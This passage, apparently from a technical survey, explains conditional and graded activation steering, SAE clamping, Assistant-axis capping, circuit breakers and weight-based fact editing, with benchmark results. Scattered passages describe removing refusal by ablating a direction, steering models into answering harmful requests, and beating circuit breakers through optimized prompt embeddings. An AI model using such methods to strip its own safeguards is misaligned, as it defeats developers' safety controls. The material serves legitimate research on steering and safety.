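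Siu and colleagues tested a gate of this kind more broadly, comparing it with two forms of always-on steering. One was unrestricted, and the other discarded any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. At making models answer harmful requests, gated steering was as effective as the unrestricted form in all three models, and its side effects were nearly as small as those of the restricted form. It was generally the most effective of the three methods against hallucination, but with slightly more side effects.

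For bias, however, the gated version did poorly. Siu and colleagues suggest that the gate fired too often because questions about bias look much like the Alpaca prompts they used to set the threshold. Even when the gate fires in the right places, the vector can still change other behaviors. Gated steering against one type of hallucination left Llama 3.1 8B more openly biased, worse at moral judgments and willing to answer some harmful requests it would normally refuse.

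### DSAS: a strength for every token

CAST's gate is either on or off, and it stays that way for the whole answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, from researchers at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, presents a method (DSAS) that sets a new strength at every token and every steered layer:

new activation = (1 − h) · t + h · T(t)

The letters have different meanings here than they did above. The token's current activation is t, T(t) is what some steering method would turn it into, and h is the gate. A gate of 0.25 moves the activation a quarter of the way to T(t). If T adds αv, the result is t + hαv, the graded steering described in the first section. But T can be any steering method, so a developer can add the gate to an existing correction.

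The gate is a logistic regression, much like the basic probe in the previous section. To reduce toxic language, the researchers trained one gate per layer on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. Nobody had labeled which words made a sentence toxic, so they trained on each sentence's average activation, even though the gate later acts on single tokens. They first compressed the activations to five dimensions, because with 64 examples and more than a thousand dimensions, a classifier can always separate the two groups perfectly using some accidental difference.

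The control set is separate from the examples that define the desired behavior, which matters when that behavior is narrow. Suppose a developer wants a model to respond to one subject with a standard refusal. The desired examples are then all refusals, and a gate trained to separate the subject from refusals might also fire on ordinary text, which is neither. The control set adds examples of ordinary text on which the gate should not fire.

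The researchers trained each gate on activations from the unsteered model, but when they steer at several layers, the later gates receive activations that earlier steering has already shifted. According to the paper, this does little harm. If earlier steering has moved an activation away from toxicity, the later gate gives it a lower score and pushes less.

One demonstration used bananas instead of toxicity as the target concept so that the researchers could print the results. The model had to continue a neutral story that began "Once upon a time". Steering every input with the difference of averages made the model drift into a passage about programming. With the gate and twice the strength, it continued the story of an old man and his children. The method also worked in an image generator, where the researchers combined a vector that blurs pictures with a gate for concepts such as bananas,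 castles or elephants. Without the gate, steering blurred every picture about equally. With the gate, pictures of the target concept lost much more sharpness than others, although the blur usually covered the whole picture rather than just the target object.

In the main test, each model continued prompts designed to provoke toxic language, and a classifier scored the continuations. The table gives the toxicity in percent.

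| Method | When it acts | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Never | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | Always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | Graded, per token | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | Always on | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | Graded, per token | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | Always on | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | Graded, per token | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
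| CAST | On or off | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | Graded | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | Depends on the input | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

CAA steers by adding a difference of average activations. ITI pushes activations across a classifier's boundary, and MERA scales its push by how far an activation lies from such a boundary. LinEAS learns its shifts for all layers together. AlphaSteer learns a transformation of the activation under a constraint meant to keep its effect near zero on ordinary inputs.

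Adding DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine combinations of method and model. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity fell from 25.5 to 13.7 percent with plain steering and to 8.6 percent with DSAS added.

The older conditional methods did much worse in the same table. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST left 14.1 percent toxicity, while plain always-on steering left 4.5 percent. MERA and AlphaSteer also trailed plain steering on that model. Across the three models, CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer beat plain steering in only four of nine comparisons. These results call for some caution because a rival method's developers ran the tests, and CAST and AlphaSteer were designed for refusal, not for toxic language. Still, they show that adding a gate does not always improve steering.

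### What the limits on side effects do to the comparison

If toxicity were the only measure, the strongest always-on vector could score best by damaging the model so badly that it produced gibberish, which is rarely toxic. The researchers therefore allowed perplexity on Wikipedia sentences to rise by at most 5 percent and accuracy on the MMLU exam to fall by at most 3 percent. The table reports the lowest toxicity each method reached within those limits.

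Under this rule, if the gate stays off for Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, the developer can raise the steering strength a long way before reaching either limit. Part of DSAS's advantage therefore comes from stronger steering on the inputs where the gate fires. That is a legitimate benefit, and it addresses the problem raised in the previous section, that developers may have to weaken an always-on correction to keep its side effects tolerable.

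But methods can stop well short of these limits. On Gemma 2 2B, plain steering raised perplexity from 14.81 to 15.52, just under the maximum of about 15.55, and lowered the MMLU score from 53.1 to 51.8. CAST barely changed either, leaving them at 14.83 and 53.07. So the 4.5 and 14.1 percent figures compare a strong correction that used nearly all of the allowed perplexity increase with a weak one that had almost no measured side effects.

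CAST didn't use its allowance, possibly because its gate missed most of the toxic passages, so a stronger push on the others would barely have helped. Or the next strength the researchers tried may have broken one of the limits. A developer who can't accept any loss of ability might still prefer CAST here, although the fair comparison would be with plain steering at a lower strength.

The limits also measure side effects only on text unrelated to toxicity, not the quality of an answer when the gate fires. In the banana demonstration, one prompt described a monkey that eats 20 bananas a day. With gated steering, the continuation no longer mentioned bananas, but it said "He lives in the file" and went on about a text file. A classifier that checks only for the unwanted concept would count that as a success.

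Braun and colleagues did measure the quality of the steered text, and their results for conditional steering were more mixed. Their gate checks whether the correction is still needed, rather than whether the subject is in scope. At each token, it measures how far the activation has moved along the line from the average negative example (0) to the average positive one (1). Above 1, the software adds nothing, because the text already shows the desired property more strongly than a typical positive example.

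In Gemma 3 4B, steering only when the condition held did less damage to the summaries than always-on steering, but it also weakened control. For summaries of scientific papers, the effect on readability was 0.41 smaller, with a spread of 0.3, and the loss of quality was 0.08 smaller, with a spread of 0.2. For news summaries, the effect on sentiment was 0.12 smaller, with a spread of 0.3, so that difference may be noise. Both versions used α = 1. Lowering the strength of the always-on vector could probably also have reduced both control and damage, and it is unclear from this experiment whether the gate does any better. The combination that worked best in the study was a written instruction with a vector of moderate strength.

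### Gating single dimensions

Fereidouni and colleagues use a similar idea at a much finer scale. The usual methods shift every number, or dimension, of an activation whenever the gate is open. Many of these dimensions carry no information about the target concept, and others may already have the value that the correction is supposed to produce. Shifting either kind disturbs the model for nothing. Their method, GAPS, was published in September 2026 and adds two masks to the formula from the first section:

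new activation = h + α · g · (m_sep ⊙ m_post) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Each mask contains a 0 or a 1 for every dimension, and the vector shifts only the dimensions where both masks have a 1.

The developer computes the first mask, m_sep, once in advance. For each dimension, the developer calculates the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probability of 0.5 means that the dimension doesn't help distinguish toxic examples from harmless ones. The mask keeps only dimensions whose probability differs from 0.5 by far more than chance would explain. With 700 examples of each kind, the probability must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

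The software recomputes the second mask, m_post, at every token. It treats a dimension's values in toxic text as one bell curve and its values in harmless text as another, and applies the correction only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread, the vector shifts a value of 1.5 but not 0.5.

With Gemma 3 4B, 6.5 percent of the unsteered continuations were toxic. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.5 percent, and DSAS with both masks reduced it to 0.48 percent, under the same kind of limits on perplexity and MMLU. The second mask, which identifies the dimensions that are expressing a concept at the moment, helped more than the first, which identifies the dimensions that can express it. The second mask alone brought toxicity down to 1.3 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for the first alone. In all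 eight combinations of model, task and token-level gate, the best result included the second mask.

Perplexity was 16.5 in the 0.48 percent result and 15.8 with DSAS alone, so part of the improvement came from the stronger steering that the masks allowed. On Qwen 3 1.7B, adding the first mask to the second raised toxicity slightly, from 1.9 to 2.3 percent. Everyday concepts were also harder to remove than toxicity. When the researchers tried to stop Gemma from mentioning clouds, babies, footballs and the like, DSAS with both masks still left 53 percent of the original mentions, compared with 68 percent for DSAS alone.

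Fereidouni and colleagues also tested their masks with CAST and found similar improvements. But they treat CAST as a gate that rechecks the condition at every token, whereas the original checks only the prompt, so their figures for CAST don't measure how the original would do on these tests.

### Low side effects without a gate

All of these methods try to limit a vector's damage by restricting where it acts. *Don't Lose Focus*, a May 2026 paper from researchers at Cambridge and Oxford, describes a method called SKOP that instead changes the vector so that it does less damage, and applies it to every input.

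SKOP depends on how models use attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. Each layer has many attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each token in the text. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that token gets. Some steering methods add their vector to the queries. If the vector is r and the strength is λ, the difference between the scores of tokens i and j changes by

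λ · r · (k_i − k_j) / √d

where k_i and k_j are the two keys and d is the length of the lists. Attention depends only on such differences, so this expression covers everything that the vector can do to it.

On ordinary tasks, an attention head typically gave 80 percent of its attention to fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens. Steering moved attention from these important tokens to the rest. When the researchers steered a model toward power-seeking and gave it math problems, it often wrote that information was missing. In one case it wrote that the price of a pizza was "not provided", although the problem included it.

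Removing every part of the vector that affects attention also removes the steering, because such a vector acts only through attention. SKOP therefore removes only some of it. It collects the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens on a sample of ordinary tasks, and finds the few directions that account for 90 percent of their size. Then it removes the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions, but only in the 20 percent of heads where the vector would divert the most attention. The vector can still shift attention among the important tokens, which may be how it keeps its effect.

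The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model rated corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, from 1 to 4. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are truthful and informative, ARC tests science knowledge, and GSM8K tests grade-school math.

| Method | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Plain query steering, always on | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
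| SKOP, always on | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| CAST, conditional | 2.28 | 58.2 | 40.5 | 41.8 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's abilities. The model's math score fell by almost 9 points with SKOP and by more than 50 with plain query steering. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched for a fact in a text of 16,000 tokens. It found the fact 98 percent of the time with no steering, 88 percent with SKOP and 73 percent with plain query steering.

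An always-on correction can therefore have fairly small side effects, and in this comparison they were much smaller than a conditional method's. But the test suited CAST badly. The model runs unchanged when CAST's gate is off, so a drop of 33 points in math means that the gate must have fired on at least a third of the math problems, on average. CAST works best when the condition is a recognizable subject such as hate speech. Almost any question could call for truthfulness, so it is hard to say when a gate for it should stay closed.

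The paper also used whichever strength steered each behavior most, with no limit on side effects. This helps explain why its losses are much larger than the changes of less than 2 percent in reasoning that Siu and colleagues found. SKOP works only for vectors added to queries, and it needs a sample of ordinary tasks, much as DSAS needs its control set.

SKOP also protects only the model's other abilities and doesn't limit where the target behavior appears. With the power-seeking vector and SKOP, the model solved the pizza problem correctly but still added power-seeking remarks to its answer. That works for a developer who wants a change of tone everywhere. With a refusal vector, however, the main side effect is that the model refuses harmless questions, and preventing that requires a gate.

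## Corrections whose size depends on how strongly the concept is present

The graded corrections described so far use a separate gate to set their strength. Others need no gate, because a single calculation both measures the concept and corrects for it. The software runs this calculation on every input.

### Adding, removing and capping

Suppose that a direction r of length 1 represents a concept. The component of an activation h along r, written h · r, shows how much of the concept h contains. To compute it, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A developer who wants less of the concept can choose among three operations:

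- Addition, h' = h − 3r, subtracts the same vector every time.
- Directional ablation, h' = h − (h · r)r, subtracts the whole component, whatever its size.
- Capping at a limit of 2, h' = h − max(h · r − 2, 0)r, subtracts only what exceeds the limit.

The table applies them to invented activations of two numbers each, with r = (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation h | h · r | Addition | Ablation | Cap at 2 |
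|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent: (4, −3) | 0 | (2.2, −5.4) | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Concept weak: (4.6, −2.2) | 1 | (2.8, −4.6) | (4, −3) | (4.6, −2.2) |
| Concept strong: (7, 1) | 5 | (5.2, −1.4) | (4, −3) | (5.2, −1.4) |
| Opposite of concept: (2.8, −4.6) | −2 | (1, −7) | (4, −3) | (2.8, −4.6) |

Only addition changes the neutral activation in the first row. Ablation doesn't change it, but makes all four activations identical, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish whether the concept was strong, weak or absent. It also raises the activation in the last row, which already pointed away from the concept. The cap changes only the strong case, so weak expressions of the concept remain.

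Directional ablation is best known from work on refusal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction mediates refusal and that ablating it controls whether a model complies. Here the ablation removes a safety behavior instead of adding one.

A developer can also build the ablation into the weights. If W is a weight matrix whose output the model adds to the activations, replacing it with W − r(rᵀW) removes the r component from that output. Doing this to every such matrix, including the token embedding matrix, has the same effect as ablating at every layer while the model runs. The change is permanent, but it doesn't affect outputs that had no component along r.

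Ablation and capping use the same direction to measure the concept and to correct for it. This may work poorly, because in the AxBench results described earlier, the directions that detected a concept best were often poor at steering.

### Clamping a latent to zero or to a high value

SAE latents separate the two jobs. In the SAEs that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the value of a latent is

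f = ReLU(w · h + b)

The encoder weights w and the number b are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A separate decoder direction d gives the latent's contribution to the activation, which is f times d. Clamping the latent to a value c therefore amounts to

h' = h + (c − f)d

provided the software adds only this difference to the original activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would change every input, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to about a third unexplained.

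Clamping a latent with activation f to a value c adds (c − f)d, where d is the latent's direction. If c is 0, an inactive latent gets no correction, and a latent at 5 gets −5d. If c is 10, the inactive latent gets +10d, and the latent at 5 gets only +5d. Clamping to a high value therefore affects every token, and the correction is largest where the concept is absent.

Latents are usually inactive. The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs had about a million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, so the average latent was active on less than 0.03 percent of tokens. Clamping it to 10 would affect every token, whereas clamping it to zero would affect only the few on which it was already active.

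Anthropic publicly demonstrated the second kind in May 2024. It increased the activation of a latent that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, most replies began to mention the bridge, even where it was irrelevant. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The demonstration was meant to produce this effect, but a correction that worked the same way would have side effects on nearly every request.

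*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later remake with an open model, found that clamping a latent to a fixed value worked better than adding a fixed amount. The concept appeared more often and the text stayed fluent. A plausible reason is that clamping adds less when the latent is already active, so it doesn't keep adding the full amount to text that already mentions the tower. The workable range of strengths was still narrow, around half the size of a typical activation at that layer.

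One difficulty with clamping to zero is that a latent's label may describe only its highest values. The bridge latent's strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, concludes from Anthropic's automated ratings that the median text on which the latent is active is irrelevant to the bridge. It roughly estimates from Anthropic's graph that less than a tenth of activations are high enough to justify the name.

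If a developer clamped the latent to zero, most of the corrections would apply to unrelated text, but they would be small because each correction is proportional to the latent's value. A commenter on the post warned that removing these low values would make the model less capable if other computations rely on them, but also noted that Anthropic had some evidence to the contrary for a latent related to code errors. One remedy is to correct only when the latent exceeds about half its maximum, a threshold the discussion suggested for interpreting latents. This would leave the unrelated text unchanged but miss weaker mentions of the target.

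### Suppressing regular expressions in generated code

The best-known practical trial of conditional SAE steering is *Sieve*, a December 2024 case study by Tilde Research with Adam Karvonen. It began with a problem at Benchify, a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs. The model kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, although its instructions told it not to. Benchify had found that tests with simpler string operations were less likely to produce false positives. Stronger wording in the prompt didn't solve the problem and could make the model follow its other instructions less well. Asking a second model to rewrite the answers didn't work either.

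Tilde Research found SAE latents that respond to regular expressions and used them to steer the model away from writing regular expressions. It tested a constant version that always applies the change and conditional versions that apply it only when the latents are active, either token by token or for a whole input. The baselines were steering vectors and linear probes. The team generated 200 answers per method and used the MMLU exam to check for lost ability. It reported that the SAE methods consistently gave better trade-offs than the baselines on Gemma and Llama models.

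Sieve ran in a research setup, but Benchify never deployed it because the company had other priorities. The study also didn't compare Sieve with an obvious alternative, checking the finished code for regular expressions and regenerating it if any appear. The developers agreed that this would be a strong baseline. The number of attempts it needs depends on the number of rules. If a model breaks one rule in 10 percent of its answers, getting an acceptable answer takes 1.11 attempts on average. With 20 such rules, each independent of the others, it takes 8.2.

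In a forum discussion of the results, one researcher said they had expected careful prompting to give finer control than changing the activations. Another replied that the SAE method's low damage was unsurprising, because this form of steering does nothing when the latent is inactive, whereas a prompt is present on every input. On this view, the low damage comes largely from applying the correction conditionally, and a conditional correction built from another detector might do as well. A further exchange extended the point to clamping to zero in general and to directional ablation, both of which should do little unless the latent or direction is present.

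The argument depends on how good the encoder is as a classifier, as its proponent acknowledged. Regular expressions are a favorable case because a latent can detect their distinctive notation. Harder concepts are less promising, given the weak detection results for SAE latents described earlier, which *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* extends to difficult conditions. Tilde Research's method did outperform probes, but one forum participant estimated about a 30 percent chance that the team had just been unlucky with the probes' training data.

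### A floor along the Assistant axis

The most thorough test of capping was on the model's persona, a broader target than regular expressions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models shift from their usual helpful character into others. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a ghost or a pirate, and recorded the average activation for each. The Assistant axis is the model's average activation in its default state minus its average activation across the roles it fully adopted.

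The models stayed near the default end of this axis when users asked for help with code, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the model's own nature. Harmful answers were rare at the default end and more common elsewhere, but the role also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

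The correction, which the researchers call activation capping, is

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is the limit. Despite its name, this version sets a minimum for how much the model resembles the Assistant, with no maximum. With τ = 2, an activation at 3 stays where it is, and one at −1 moves up by 3, to 2.

To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured the positions of 912,000 answers, most from the roles and the rest from the default persona. They tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and applied each over different ranges of layers, because capping a single layer had too little effect. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

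Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona and then asked for something harmful. The models' scores did not fall overall on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few of the scores slightly. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information. With the cap, it still played the part but steered the user toward legal alternatives or refused.

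Without the cap, these prompts succeeded at least 65 percent of the time, so after a 60 percent reduction, roughly a quarter or more would still get a harmful answer. The researchers also chose the settings from a sweep over the same kinds of tests that they report, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. None of the models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

The cap also acts more often in ordinary use than the formula suggests. The 25th percentile is close to the average position of the model's default answers. Individual answers and tokens vary around that average, so the cap probably shifts many that need no correction. The unchanged test scores are therefore stronger evidence that small shifts toward the default do little harm than that the correction stays off.

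### Training the dependence into the weights

Ablation, clamping and capping rely on a formula that someone wrote down. Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, train a model to behave in a similar way. The developer prepares one set of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations, then trains a small addition to the weights with a two-part objective:

loss = a · ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + b · ‖h_old − h_new‖ on ordinary text

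The activations h_old come from the original model and h_new from the model being trained, at the same layers and tokens. The coefficients a and b weight the two parts of the loss. The first part falls to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one, and the second penalizes any change. When the trained model starts on a harmful answer, its activations move away from those that would have produced the rest of the answer, and the text tends to break off or turn into nonsense.

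A circuit breaker's weights are always present, and training has made their effect large on harmful text and small on ordinary text, so no component has to check for harm. This method doesn't require finding a single direction for harmfulness, and it acts on what the model is about to write, however the user phrased the request. But it lacks ablation's arithmetic guarantee that an activation stays unchanged whenever its component along the ablated direction is zero. A circuit breaker leaves ordinary text alone only to the extent that the text resembles the ordinary conversations used in training. It also fails to stop some harmful output. Other researchers later got harmful answers from models with circuit breakers, for example by optimizing the lists of numbers that represent the prompt instead of its words.

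### What happens where the concept is absent

The claim that these corrections are harmless when idle assumes that an absent concept leaves a component of zero. For a latent this can be exactly true, thanks to the ReLU. For a direction it almost never is. The component is a sum of thousands of products, and on ordinary text it may average 1, say, rather than 0. Ablation would then shift ordinary text by that amount at every token. A developer can avoid most of this by measuring the ordinary average m and moving the component to m instead of to zero:

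h' = h − (h · r − m)r

Overlap between concepts is harder to remove. Templeton and colleagues work from the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If that is right, some overlap is unavoidable, because a space of 5,000 dimensions has room for only 5,000 mutually perpendicular directions.

Ablating r also weakens any other concept whose direction overlaps with r. Suppose that an activation contains only a different concept s, at strength 4, and that the cosine similarity between r and s is 0.5. The component along r is then 2, although the target concept is absent, and ablating r lowers the strength of s from 4 to 3. In general, the fraction of s lost is the square of the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.1 removes 1 percent of s and a similarity of 0.5 removes 25 percent. Capping the component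 along r at 2 would leave this activation unchanged, but would reduce s if its strength rose above 4.

Language is one of the things that overlap with the Assistant axis. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, compared with 0.97 between two independent runs in English. They then compared the model's default state in each language with the limits that Lu and colleagues' method sets from English text. The default was above the limit in English and below it in all 30 other languages, generally furthest below in languages with little text on the web.

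A cap that seems to do nothing in English would therefore act strongly on ordinary answers in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues measured only these positions and did not run the cap, so we don't know whether the extra push would hurt. It might even help, since models tend to be less safe in such languages. Their steering tests in nine languages give some evidence that the direction of the push is right. Adding the English axis reduced harmful answers nearly as well as adding each language's own, and at high strength the two were statistically indistinguishable. However, Yoo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to set the limit, which determines the size of the push, separately for each language.

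## Editing facts in the weights or behind a scope check

Steering, clamping and capping change how a model behaves, but developers may also want to change a single fact it states. Suppose a model's training data ended while Theresa May was prime minister of the United Kingdom, and its developer wants it to name her successor, Boris Johnson. The developer can write the new fact into the weights, which the model uses for every input, or store it separately and use it only for relevant questions.

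An *edit* is a correction that replaces one answer with another. (Removing an answer without supplying a new one is unlearning, the subject of the next section.) Researchers judge an edit by three tests:

- *Success*: the model answers "Boris Johnson" when someone asks who the UK prime minister is.
- *Generality*: it gives the same answer to paraphrases, and it answers related questions accordingly, such as whether Theresa May is the prime minister.
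- *Locality*: its other answers stay the same, including those to similar questions, such as who the US president is.

Most results below come from two sets of test questions. zsRE contains real facts, and CounterFact contains deliberately false ones, such as that Lower Assam is in Romania. On CounterFact, researchers usually count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model that has broken down completely still scores about 50 percent. zsRE is stricter, because the new answer must be the model's most probable answer overall. Both mostly test whether an edit holds when the question is paraphrased, and leave out other facts that follow from the edit.

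### Writing a fact into a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They added noise to the name of a statement's subject, which often made the model lose the right answer. Then they restored the original activation at one token and one layer at a time to see which activations brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, one place where restoring the activation was effective was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, which is "Kingdom" in our example. Most of the effect there came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

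The feed-forward part contains two weight matrices. The first turns the activation into a list of numbers called a key (unrelated to the keys in attention). The second, W, turns the key k into a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the activation. The researchers' editing method, ROME, treats W as a memory in which the key identifies the subject and the value holds what the model knows about it. An edit takes three steps:

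1. The software runs the model on short random texts that end in "United Kingdom" and averages the keys at the last token. This gives k*.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Boris Johnson". The search also keeps the model's continuations of "United Kingdom is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as a country.
3. It changes W so that k* retrieves v*.

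Many changes to W would achieve the third step. ROME chooses the one that disturbs the existing keys K and values V least:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

Nobody has a full list of a model's keys, but the solution needs only the matrix C = KKᵀ, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is a rank-one change, meaning that it reads one direction in the keys and writes one direction into the values. Multiplying it by any other key k shows what the edit does to other inputs:

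change in value = s(k) · (v* − Wk*), where s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The factor s(k) works like the graded gates in the previous sections, although nobody trained it as a detector. It is 1 for the edited key and small for most others, but it is exactly 0 only for keys perpendicular to C⁻¹k*. If it were 0.05 for "Canada", every mention of Canada would receive 5 percent of the change meant for the United Kingdom. A leak of that size from one edit hardly matters, but leaks from thousands of edits can add up.

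The factor also depends more on the subject than on the question. A prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom produces a similar key and receives nearly the whole change, so the second step of ROME has to find a value that changes the answer about the prime minister and little else. A question that names only Boris Johnson produces a different key, so the edit may barely affect it.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, no longer requires each new fact to fit exactly. It minimizes the total error on old and new facts together, which gives the change

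Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys, R is the difference between the desired values and the current ones, and C₀ is a weighted version of C. A higher weight protects old facts more. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J.

MEMIT inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J at once, with 96.7 percent success and 89.7 percent on paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 percent to 26.6 percent. ROME, which had to insert the facts one at a time, reached 21.0 percent success and reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9 percent.

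### What happens as edits accumulate

Facts change at different times, so a model may need repeated edits. The United Kingdom, for example, had three prime ministers in 2022. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports the results of using MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one at a time. The model's answers about neighboring facts grew steadily worse. It also lost earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

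Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to stop the leak by forcing its size to zero for facts that the model should keep. Their method collects the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component. It then multiplies each change by a matrix P that keeps only the part along those directions, which mathematicians call the null space:

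ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In theory, every sampled fact then keeps its value, whatever the edit. In practice the values can shift slightly, because the method also allows changes along directions in which the keys have a small component. A separate penalty limits how much each new edit disturbs earlier ones.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had a 98.9 percent success rate on CounterFact, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. But its score on closely related facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent. The guarantee covers the sampled facts, not their neighbors, and it depends on the sample's size. With a tenth of the sample, that score fell to 56.1 percent.

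Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly matched the original scores at 2,000 edits, then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B scored between 49 and 50 percent on success, paraphrases and locality, as a broken model would. By 10,000 edits, its success score had partly recovered to 69 percent, and GPT-J's had returned to 98 percent. The researchers could not tell whether that recovery was real or an artifact of the evaluation.

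The edits also damaged broader abilities. Llama's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000, the model became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous. None of the edits concerned refusal, so a developer who only updates facts can still weaken a safety behavior.

AlphaEdit also failed on Phi 3 and Gemma 2 2B after only 2,000 edits. It may have failed on Gemma because the model rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the activation, so the edit doesn't have the effect the formula assumes.

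*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., November 2026) linked the breakdown to the growth of the edited weights. In the worst case, their size grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit is computed without accounting for earlier ones. It grows logarithmically if each edit has a penalty for disturbing earlier ones, as in AlphaEdit, and stays below a fixed limit if the developer solves for all edits together.

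Their method reaches the same solution as a single batch while adding one fact at a time. In simplified form, each step is

W_new = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the new key and value, λ is the weight given to new facts, and A is a running total that summarizes every key so far, old and new. The software updates A before each step, so it never needs to store the full list of edits. The equivalence is exact only if the keys and target changes stay fixed, which the developer can ensure by computing them from the original model, and if edits to one layer don't alter the targets for the next.

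After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3 8B, the MEMIT version of this method still had a success rate of 91.3 percent on CounterFact and 90.9 percent on zsRE. In the CounterFact run, MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5 percent after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5 percent after all 10,000. This is much better than earlier methods, which collapsed. The success measure on CounterFact was also stricter than AlphaEdit's, because the new answer had to be the most probable one.

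CounterFact locality, however, was only 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits and 8.8 percent after 10,000. The test itself may explain part of these low scores. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that, by one accuracy measure, unedited Llama 3 8B scored 35.7 percent on about half of a CounterFact test set and zero on the rest. Low locality scores therefore mean little without the unedited model's score on the same questions.

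Other researchers instead choose where to write each fact. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to pick different layers for different facts. In its examples, Llama 3 8B still gave both early and recent edits correctly after 20,000 edits, while models edited with older methods often lost the early ones or produced nonsense. Making several edits to the same subject remains difficult. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method designed for that case outperformed its rivals on Llama 3.1 8B for up to 20 consecutive edits, but its performance had declined by the 40th.

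### A scope check around an unchanged model

SERAC, the retrieval method of Mitchell and colleagues, avoids this accumulation by leaving the weights unchanged. It stores the new fact about the prime minister in a list of edits called the edit cache. The gate described earlier, called the scope classifier, sends in-scope questions to a small model, called the counterfactual model, and all other questions to the original model.

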